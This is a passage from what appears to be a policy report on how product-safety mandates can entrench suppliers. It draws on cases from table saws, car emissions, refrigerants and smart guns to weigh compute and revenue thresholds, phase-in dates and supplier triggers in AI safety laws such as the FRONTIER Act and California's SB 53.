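The CPSC's cost estimates could not settle the matter either, because staff left royalties out of the rule's cost. This is normal practice in cost-benefit analysis, since a royalty moves money from one party to another without using up resources. But it means that a rule can show the same net benefit whether the patent holder charges 8 percent or 30, provided people keep buying the saws. Measuring the effect of a monopoly requires a separate estimate of what buyers would pay.

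In August 2025, with Feldman as acting chairman, the CPSC dropped the proposal. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) grouped the proposal with several unrelated rules and listed reduced competition among its general objections, but did not discuss saws specifically. A Federal Register notice (2025) formalized the withdrawal on September 29. Consumer Reports had urged the agency to finish the rule in *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR 2.1.24* (2024), noting that blade injuries sent about 87 people a day to emergency departments. After the withdrawal, ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* quoted consumer advocates who called the decision "politics and cruelty". The withdrawal spared buyers a possible monopoly, but most new saws are still sold without a brake.

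The rule's wording was about as neutral as a safety rule can be, but the CPSC proposed to make the technology compulsory before it knew who controlled the ways of providing it. An AI rule that set a minimum detection rate for output filters could have the same fault, and counting the filters that pass would not show who controls them. AI developers would probably have more ways round a patent than saw makers had, because they can combine training, filters and monitoring to reach the same result. But if a company asks for a rule and promises cheap licences, the regulator should get that promise in writing before the rule is final. The promise should cover every relevant patent and bind any later owner.

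### The 1975 car-emission standards

The CPSC withdrew its rule before any deadline arrived, so nobody found out what the agency would have done if most saw makers had missed it. American regulators had faced that question half a century earlier. In 1970 Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress knew that carmakers did not yet have the technology and meant to force them to develop it, but it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if the technology was not available, the manufacturers had tried in good faith and the public interest required it.

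Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester asked for the extra year, but the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May 1972. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had run for the required 50,000 miles. The EPA relied on calculations that adjusted the companies' results for expected differences from the tests, such as replacement parts and the fuel that 1975 cars would use.

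One EPA official explained that wrongly refusing the extra year seemed safer than wrongly granting it. The agency could relax the limits later if nobody could comply, but it could hardly take the year back if the technology turned out to work.

A federal appeals court disagreed in February 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973). It reasoned that because about one American job in seven depended on making cars, the government would not shut down any of the three big manufacturers for failing to meet the limits. The government would probably relax the limits to whatever the slowest of the three could achieve.

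Relaxing the limits late would have hurt Ford, which appeared to be ahead of General Motors. Ford had concentrated on what the EPA considered the most effective kind of catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that burns off pollutants. To meet the original limits, it would have had to buy equipment and redesign its cars well before the deadline. If the government then relaxed the limits, Ford's cars would cost more than its competitors' and, with the emission controls of the time, drive worse, and buyers would not choose them for their cleaner exhaust. The court could see no remedy for this once production had started.

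A year's delay, by contrast, would do relatively little harm to air quality, because the 1974 limits already required large reductions. The court therefore held that wrongly refusing the suspension would be worse than wrongly granting it. It told the EPA to justify its predictions properly and decide again within 60 days.

Leventhal also considered what should happen when only some companies can comply. International Harvester had shown that its light trucks could not meet the limits, and the EPA answered that other companies would make enough vehicles to satisfy basic demand. The court rejected this argument for light trucks, which it thought Congress had not meant the limits to cover. But it refused to exempt International Harvester alone, since other makers' light trucks had the same difficulty and a firm with its own exemption could undercut those that complied. For passenger cars, the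 court was inclined to accept the EPA's view that the limits could stand as long as the industry could generally meet demand, even if buyers had fewer models.

When feasibility is judged by total supply, a standard can count as feasible even if some manufacturers cannot meet it, so the test does not protect the number of suppliers. A large company that fails to meet the standard may get a delay because the economy depends on it, but a small one may go out of business because its customers can buy elsewhere.

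Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on April 11, 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons. EPA staff had estimated, with 95 percent confidence, the minimum share of each company's sales that could meet the original limits. The minimum was 93 percent for General Motors, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. For the whole industry it was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to meet basic demand.

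These estimates put General Motors well ahead of Ford, though the court had named Ford as the probable leader two months earlier. The court had relied on the 1972 record, and General Motors had since run a new fleet of test cars. A ranking of companies can go out of date before a rule based on it takes effect.

The suspension came with temporary limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere:

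| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limit for 1974 cars | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary limit for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected every conventional car sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, to need a catalytic converter, and most cars elsewhere to manage without one. He had considered a single, intermediate national limit. The objection was that it would affect companies unevenly. A company slightly behind in engine design might have to put converters on all its cars, while one slightly ahead needed hardly any. The weaker companies would carry most of the cost and risk, and the leaders would learn little about making converters. Under the separate California limit, every manufacturer had to fit converters,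 but only to a small part of its production.

The staged start also addressed a shortage of manufacturing capacity. Under a national requirement, an industry that had never mass-produced converters would have had to make more than ten million in the first year. Some suppliers of converter parts warned of production trouble, and Ruckelshaus took their warnings seriously because these suppliers would lose sales if the requirement were delayed.

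Relaxing a rule for companies that are slow to comply gives them a reason to stay slow. Per dollar of sales, Chrysler had been spending about a third as much on emission control as Ford and General Motors. Ruckelshaus wrote that this troubled him, and he ordered Chrysler to produce six volumes of documents so he could judge whether it had made a good-faith effort. Suspicion was natural because the industry's four largest companies had settled a federal suit accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls. Such a good-faith test is useful, but it requires a regulator to judge a company's engineering choices from the company's own files.

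Two Japanese companies had found ways to comply without a converter. Honda's CVCC engine had a modified combustion chamber that burned fuel more cleanly, and every Honda car the EPA tested met the original 1975 limits easily. Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, met them with a rotary engine that used 15 to 17 percent more fuel than a conventional one. Ruckelshaus expected both companies to put pressure on American manufacturers in California, where the two Japanese companies sold a disproportionate share of their cars. A law requiring converters would have forced Honda to add a part its engine did not need.

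The numerical limit let a newcomer, Honda, enter with a better method, but the rest of the industry could not have adopted it by the 1975 deadline. Ruckelshaus thought that other manufacturers would need well over five years to convert their factories to Honda's engine, and General Motors, which was negotiating with Honda, did not yet know exactly how the engine worked.

The same thing could happen with an AI rule. A government might announce a strict limit on dangerous answers, find that two of the largest developers could not meet it, and relax it because hospitals, banks and public offices relied on their models. The developer that had complied would then have a model that refused more requests and cost more to run. To avoid this, a legislature could first apply the strict limit to one dangerous use across all the covered developers, much as the EPA started with one state. The argument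 about production capacity is weaker for software, which companies can copy almost for nothing, but it does apply to independent verifiers, which depend on trained staff.

### Europe's rule on car refrigerants

Honda's engine showed that more than one technology could meet a single numerical limit. A European limit on refrigerants in car air conditioning also left several technologies open, but nearly the whole industry chose the same one. Directive 2006/40/EC, adopted in 2006, phased out refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150. Global warming potential is the warming a kilogram of a gas causes over a century, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The usual refrigerant, R-134a, had a value of about 1,400. The directive applied to new types of car from 2011 and to all new cars from 2017.

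Carbon dioxide was one lawful replacement, with a score of 1 by definition, but it works at much higher pressure, so carmakers would have had to redesign the compressor, hoses and seals. R-152a also scored under 150, but it is flammable and would have needed a different layout to keep it away from passengers. Honeywell and DuPont offered a new chemical, R-1234yf, which scored about 4 and worked in systems similar to those carmakers already built. Manufacturers wanted one refrigerant for cars sold worldwide, and by 2010 most had chosen R-1234yf. Honeywell and DuPont held important patents on it and had agreed to cooperate in producing it.

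R-1234yf was in short supply when the directive began to apply, so the European Commission said it would not act until the end of 2012 against carmakers that went on using R-134a in new vehicle types. In December 2011 it had also opened an antitrust investigation, partly into an allegation that Honeywell had kept quiet about its patents while an industry group was evaluating the refrigerant, and had then failed to license them on fair terms. The formal charges, sent to both companies in October 2014, were about their cooperation. In the Commission's preliminary view, their agreement had limited the supply of R-1234yf and slowed its technical development. Both companies denied breaking the law, and no fine or infringement decision appears to have followed.

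The case could not have brought carmakers quick relief in any event, because the charges came almost four years after the directive began to apply. By then, most manufacturers had already designed their new models around the refrigerant.

In 2012 Daimler reported that R-1234yf had caught fire in its simulated crash tests, and it refused to use the chemical in new Mercedes models. Other carmakers and the producers disputed that the risk was serious. The German authorities let Daimler keep using R-134a, which the EU's Court of Justice later held to be a breach of EU law. Several years after its report, Daimler began selling cars that used carbon dioxide in their air conditioning. The limit of 150 did leave a real alternative, but even a company with Daimler's money needed years to develop it and missed the legal deadline in the meantime.

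The directive named no product and set a limit that several substances could meet, but it included no check on which one carmakers would collectively choose. AI developers may also prefer a common safeguard, because customers and auditors would have to learn only one system, and a filter that fits existing software will look cheaper than one that requires a redesign. A drafter who lists the lawful alternatives should therefore ask developers which they expect to use and how long it would take them to switch. If nearly all name the same product, the regulator can examine the owner's patents and supply agreements before the duty begins, while developers can still choose something else.

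### New Jersey's smart-gun law

Unlike the European directive, which set its dates in advance, New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 made its timing depend on when personalised handguns went on sale. Only an authorised person can fire these "smart guns", which recognise, for example, a fingerprint or a radio signal from a ring or watch. Legislators hoped they would prevent accidents, suicides and shootings with stolen weapons, but nobody was selling one when the law passed.

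New Jersey therefore required dealers to sell only personalised handguns once the technology had reached the market. The requirement would apply about three years after the state's attorney general found that a personalised handgun was on retail sale, with exceptions such as weapons for the police. One manufacturer could trigger it by delivering a single production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States.

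This meant that a sale in one state could trigger a ban in another. In 2014 a German company, Armatix, tried to sell the iP1, a pistol that worked only near a matching wristwatch. A California gun shop linked to the pistol faced an angry campaign and denied selling it. Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, announced that he would stock it but dropped the plan almost at once after receiving threats, including death threats. Many gun owners had no objection to a smart gun as an extra choice but objected strongly to one whose sale might take ordinary handguns off the shelves in New Jersey.

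The attorney general concluded later that year that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because someone other than the authorised user could fire it if the watch was close enough. Dealers could not be sure of this when deciding whether to sell the gun, and the threat of the duty was enough to keep it out of shops.

The New Jersey law was probably not the only obstacle to the iP1, which was expensive, fired small-calibre ammunition and depended on electronics that many buyers did not trust. It is hard to say how well it would have sold without the law. But the law gave opponents a reason to stop the first sale, and without sales a manufacturer could not improve the product or attract competitors.

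If the iP1 had met the definition and no other company had followed, Armatix would have been the only lawful source of new handguns for most buyers in New Jersey. One qualifying product was enough under the statute, which did not require a second supplier, a reasonable price or enough production to meet demand.

In 2019, New Jersey replaced the mandate with a law that lets dealers keep selling ordinary handguns but requires them to offer at least one personalised model once a state commission has approved one. The small-business advocates in the table-saw case had suggested a similar rule, which would have let manufacturers keep selling ordinary saws if they also sold one with a brake. Such rules give up some safety because buyers can still choose the more dangerous product. That is a serious drawback for AI models that could help someone build a weapon, because most of the people at risk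 don't choose the model.

The New Jersey law's trigger is the part that someone drafting an AI law is most likely to copy by accident. A bill might require every developer to install a monitor for AI agents within two years of the first approved monitor going on sale. The first vendor would then have a head start in a compulsory market. A developer that had built a good monitor for its own use could avoid triggering the requirement by not selling it, without threats or boycotts. A fixed start date would remove that power, and the regulator could still be allowed to postpone the date once, for a limited time, if fewer than two independent suppliers were ready.

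## Deciding which developers a rule covers and when it starts

New Jersey's law bound every gun dealer in the state. An AI safety law can bind everyone who trains a model or only a handful of companies. This choice has become part of a dispute about who gains from such laws. Critics say large AI companies want safety rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Supporters answer that the rules exempt small firms.

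### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. R Street, a free-market think tank, expects it in AI because of a pattern that the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the leading developers to the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but argues that rules backed by such coalitions usually burden small firms and newcomers the most.

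The leading developers do have a motive, because they face heavy competition and could profit from a rule that reduced the number of rivals. By R Street's account, the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. But its essay gives no figure for what any AI law costs a small firm. R Street would rather leave safety to private bodies such as insurers and rating agencies. Rating agencies are an awkward example because that market is itself concentrated, with three agencies issuing more than 90 percent of American credit ratings.

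David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, made the charge more bluntly in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that California's SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, also describes the bill as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies".

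Amodei's reply is strong for start-ups that build products such as travel assistants on Anthropic's model. They are customers, so Anthropic loses if a law ruins them. But a start-up that trains its own large model is a competitor, and the exemption protects it only until it grows.

A company can also benefit from weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft requires outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

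The draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The federal law would override state frontier AI laws, and Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

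Hashim thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns, though he praised the provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against the company than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording.

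Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too many firms. It treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can place light duties on many firms. But if evaluators compete to be cheap and undemanding, start-ups covered because of the low threshold would pay little, which weakens the objection to broad coverage on grounds of cost, even though the public would also benefit little.

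AI companies' lobbying for weaker rules is better documented than their lobbying for stricter ones. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of tactics that enable capture. The arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. The study does not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news coverage is a poor sample of lobbying, much of which takes place in private. Still, a drafter who watches only for companies seeking strict rules could miss the more common kind of pressure.

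### What data-protection law did to small firms

Nobody has yet measured how an AI safety law changes the number of competing developers. The closest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect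 lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

The vendors lost business because of their customers' choices. The GDPR did not require websites to prefer large suppliers, but websites can be liable for what their vendors do with data, so they probably felt safer with a well-known name. AI developers could react to a safety mandate in the same way. Even if a dozen firms offered acceptable filters, a developer worried about penalties might buy the one that every other developer used.

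A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found much larger effects. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the market. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

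The GDPR applied to the whole store at once, so the study has to rely heavily on timing, and other changes in the app market could account for part of the drop. The estimate of lost consumer benefit also excludes the value of privacy.

The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student who publishes an app, while the American frontier laws apply to perhaps a dozen companies. The app study is therefore a good reason to include a size threshold in an AI law, but it is weak evidence about the effects of SB 53. The vendor study is more relevant, because large developers covered by a frontier law will also choose suppliers.

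Other research is more favourable to regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. But much of the reviewed research concerns factories and pollution, so it is no closer to AI than the studies of websites and apps.

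### What AI laws cost to obey

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs are forecasts made before the EU's AI Act passed, and they cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost alone would be 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a company with €2 million in sales, but less than 0.02 percent for one with €2 billion.

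Mueller (2021) used the study's figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He predicted that a business with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. Some of the study's own researchers objected that he had applied worst-case costs too widely, since many companies already do part of the required work. The disagreement is mostly about how much of that work firms did before the law, which nobody had surveyed well.

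In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to estimate how many hours compliance with the New York RAISE Act would take. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $150 an hour, that is about $160,000 to $420,000, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales. The method is weak, and the estimates are for an earlier version of the law and cover mostly paperwork. The largest costs are likely to come from dangerous-capability tests, outside audits and any delay to a release. Developers already do much of the testing voluntarily, and no public estimate isolates what a frontier law adds to these costs.

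Actual costs will be hard to establish even after several years. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028, and a statistical study of a dozen companies can't easily separate the effect of a law from everything else that changes in AI. A legislature could gather evidence for its next revision of the thresholds by requiring each covered developer to report, in confidence, its staff hours, payments to outside firms and days spent waiting for required reviews.

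### How thresholds divide developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an outside audit every year and register every year. Every three months, it would normally also send the government a summary of risks from its internal use of models. A very large frontier developer is one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period,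 and it would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

| Rule | Training compute | Size test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
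| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations | None |

In California, developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue test must publish only a high-level transparency report, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature first set its size test at more than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models, but later amendments replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

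Revenue and spending tests cover different companies. A research laboratory that has spent $5 billion on AI but sells nothing would be exempt from the main duties under every American rule in the table, because each requires some revenue. If it had $100 million in annual sales, it would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. An established software company with $600 million in annual sales and $200 million in annual AI spending would count as large in California, once it trained a big enough model, but not under the federal bill.

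A developer could try to stay below a size threshold by splitting itself into several companies. The federal bill prevents this by adding up the revenue and spending of affiliates. It is less clear about a start-up that adapts someone else's model. The compute count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a firm that spent $10,000 adapting a free model whose training exceeded the compute limit might seem to have trained a frontier model. EU guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A similar sentence in an American law would save many small firms from having to pay for a legal opinion.

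The EU does not exempt any company from the systemic-risk duties because of its size. Its relief for small and medium-sized firms, generally those with fewer than 250 employees, mostly concerns other parts of the AI Act. These firms can use simplified technical documentation, pay lower fees for conformity assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. For most violations, their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a larger company's is the higher of the two. Such relief reduces the jump in costs when a company crosses a threshold. The federal bill's registration fee, by contrast, must cover the programme's expenses, and the text does not tie a company's share to its size.

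### A developer that crosses two thresholds

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law in its present form in 2027. A hypothetical developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its AI development spending quadruples every year. Anthropic's compute spending has grown at about that rate, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The example uses only the growth rate because Anthropic's totals include infrastructure and may include the cost of serving customers, which the bill does not count.

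| Year | AI development spending | Total for 36 months at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 million | $66 million |
| 2027 | $200 million | $263 million |
| 2028 | $800 million | $1.05 billion |
| 2029 | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2030 | $12.8 billion | $16.8 billion |

The bill tests each developer's totals on the first day of every month. If the developer spends evenly within each year, its spending total is $984 million on December 1, 2028, and $1.05 billion on January 1, 2029. If its revenue has also passed $50 million, it becomes a large developer on January 1 and has 90 days, until April 1, to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Its spending total passes $10 billion on July 1, 2030. If its revenue over the 36 months also exceeds $5 billion, it becomes a very large developer that day, 18 months after it became large. It must then hire a verifier by September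 29 if the verifier duty has begun.

A company has much more reason to hold back its research to stay below a threshold if its spending is steady than if it is growing fast. Suppose the duties of a large developer cost $6 million a year. The invented company would have to cut about $50 million from its 2028 spending to avoid becoming a large developer in January. Its spending is growing so fast that it would cross the threshold a month later anyway, so it would save only $500,000. A company that spends a steady $330 million a year would save the $6 million every year, because its 36-month total stays at $990 million.

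The bill's definition of spending makes this worse, because it includes security and evaluation. If the steady company spent another $4 million a year on safety testing, its total would eventually reach $1.002 billion and it would take on all the duties of a large developer. A drafter can fix this by leaving safety spending out of the total.

### When a capable model uses less computing power

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 cast doubt on the assumption behind compute thresholds, that more dangerous models take more computing power to train. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). An Anthropic employee clarified that this figure includes the training that follows the initial run, according to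 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The federal bill's broad way of counting would therefore not bring these models over the threshold.

Anthropic would presumably still be a frontier developer, since Kaplan wrote of most of its models, not all. But the bill requires a framework and transparency report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model as capable as any on the market without either document if the model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside all three tiers, even if it spent $30 billion a year.

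The threshold could also distort competition among large developers. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, but one used half as much computing power because its training methods were better. If the threshold falls between the two amounts, only the company with the worse methods has to comply, even though both models pose the same danger. The company with the technical lead would then gain a regulatory advantage as well.

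The problem grows as algorithms improve. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation argues that a fixed compute threshold will miss powerful new models while catching older, inefficient ones. It gives 16 months as a common doubling time for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 53 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which would shorten the time to about 27 months.

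The federal bill allows the compute threshold to change only in the wrong direction. It requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. This restriction protects small firms from an official who might extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. A better compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold but not the spending threshold. EU law is more flexible because the European Commission can change its compute threshold either way and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

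Lowering the compute threshold alone would revive Sacks's objection, which he repeated on November 30, 2026, that a limit of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's statement, published four days later, shows that the gap is less than tenfold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The proposed limit is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested, but his concern about start-ups still holds if a law doesn't also take developers' size into account.

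A drafter can address both problems by combining a limit of 10²⁵ with the federal bill's $1 billion spending test. The law would then cover the efficient models of rich companies but not a start-up that trained one model of the same size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the characteristics of the company, rather than of each model, should trigger the law. Under that approach, a company that spends enough on AI research would have to manage its risks however it trains its models.

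California will soon have to consider these choices, because its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Only the legislature can change them. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the first report, with a new one due every year. Under the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify.

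Compute does well on the first two criteria, because a developer plans its training run in advance and can calculate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. It does badly on the third. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders might have assumed that the law covered models it did not. A test of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but the developer would learn the result only after paying for training. Annual spending is easier to audit than either, and a company can usually see months ahead that it will exceed the threshold.

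### The danger from exempt developers

The damage a model can do does not depend on its developer's revenue. California's legislature warned in its findings for SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

When the law passed, the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the compute threshold, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, although tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This example shows that an exemption can leave out the models that most need safeguards. Weak safeguards, however, make a model dangerous only if it is also capable of serious harm.

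The risk of exempting a small developer depends on the kind of harm. If harm comes from accidents in ordinary use, an exempt developer with 2 percent of the market will cause roughly 2 percent of it, or somewhat more if its safeguards are worse. But people who want help with a weapon choose their model deliberately. If the covered developers' models refuse and an equally capable exempt model does not, the exempt model could attract most of the dangerous requests.

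An exemption can also cost more than it saves. Suppose full compliance would cost a small developer $6 million a year. If it would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, the expected saving is also $6 million, before counting any deaths. Even a modest reduction in risk would therefore justify the cost if the developer's model could cause such an accident. Otherwise, compliance would bring almost no benefit and might drive a competitor out of the market. Nobody knows whether a model could cause such an accident until someone tests it.

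This is a good reason to give small developers different duties instead of an exemption. Incident reports cost little, and the federal bill already requires them from every frontier developer. A government laboratory could run a short test for dangerous capabilities, at public expense, on any model above a low compute threshold, and the full duties would apply only to models that showed them. A small developer would pay nothing unless its model was dangerous. If it was, the law could still reduce the fixed cost with a standard framework or a subsidised audit, without relaxing the safeguards.

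These choices will matter more if the duties become heavier. A threshold has a small effect on competition when developers above it only have to publish a document, but it would have a much larger effect if they had to meet a technical standard. In November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

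### Start dates and phase-in

A company needs time to write a framework, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers, and a short deadline favours those that have already done so. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. Most of the companies it covered had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so three months was probably enough for them. New York allowed about a year, and Illinois allowed 18 months from signature for its framework and audit duties.

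The federal bill gives newcomers less time to comply than established companies. A developer that is already large when the bill passes would have a year to publish its framework and hire an auditor. One that becomes large later would have 90 days. It can anticipate crossing the threshold, as the worked example shows, but a good auditor may be unable to take a new client at such short notice. A drafter could give every developer 180 days from the date it qualifies to complete both tasks, and require it to report incidents from the first day.

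The EU's phase-in helps established companies in another way. General-purpose models released after August 2, 2025 must comply at once, but those on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027. The extra time makes sense for products that providers built before they knew the rules. It also lets providers of older models avoid, for up to two years, costs that new competitors must pay. The advantage is smaller than it would be for cars or table saws, because customers replace AI models quickly.

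Phasing in duties by size has the opposite effect. If the largest developers must comply a year before everyone else, they pay to find out which tests work and to train the first auditors. Smaller developers can then copy their frameworks and hire from a larger pool of auditors. However, suppliers will design their products for the largest customers, and a filter built for a company with thousands of engineers may not suit a smaller one. The regulator can reduce this risk by inviting smaller developers to try the products during the first year.

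### Waiting for enough suppliers

Some duties depend on products or services that do not exist when a law passes. A legislature can delay such a duty until suppliers appear, as New Jersey did with smart guns, but if the trigger requires only one supplier, that supplier starts with a monopoly. The FRONTIER Act's verifier duty has the same weakness because the clock starts when the government licenses the first verifier with capacity to accept an engagement.

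If a mandate takes effect only once there are two suppliers, the first has no captive market until a second enters, so it may help one do so, for example by licensing a patent. It may also be tempted to set up a sham competitor, so the law has to require independent ownership and technology. Developers that dislike the duty would gain by keeping the number of suppliers at one. They could buy the second supplier or refuse to be its first customers.

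A fixed start date that the regulator can postpone only once, as suggested earlier for agent monitors, would stop developers from blocking the duty indefinitely. The law could set the date two years ahead and require the regulator to check six months beforehand whether there were enough independent suppliers for developers to comply without the largest one. If there were too few, the regulator could postpone only the part of the duty that depended on the missing product, for up to a year. Developers would still have to test their models and report incidents.

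The law also has to cover the case where a year's delay ends without a second supplier. Dropping the duty would reward developers that had discouraged entry, and enforcing it unchanged would give the only supplier a monopoly. The regulator could instead start the duty on time and accept any other safeguard that gives comparable protection, including one that a developer builds itself. The same provision would help later if two suppliers merged or one closed, because developers could keep their models on the market without paying whatever the remaining supplier charged.

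## Requiring a result rather than a named method

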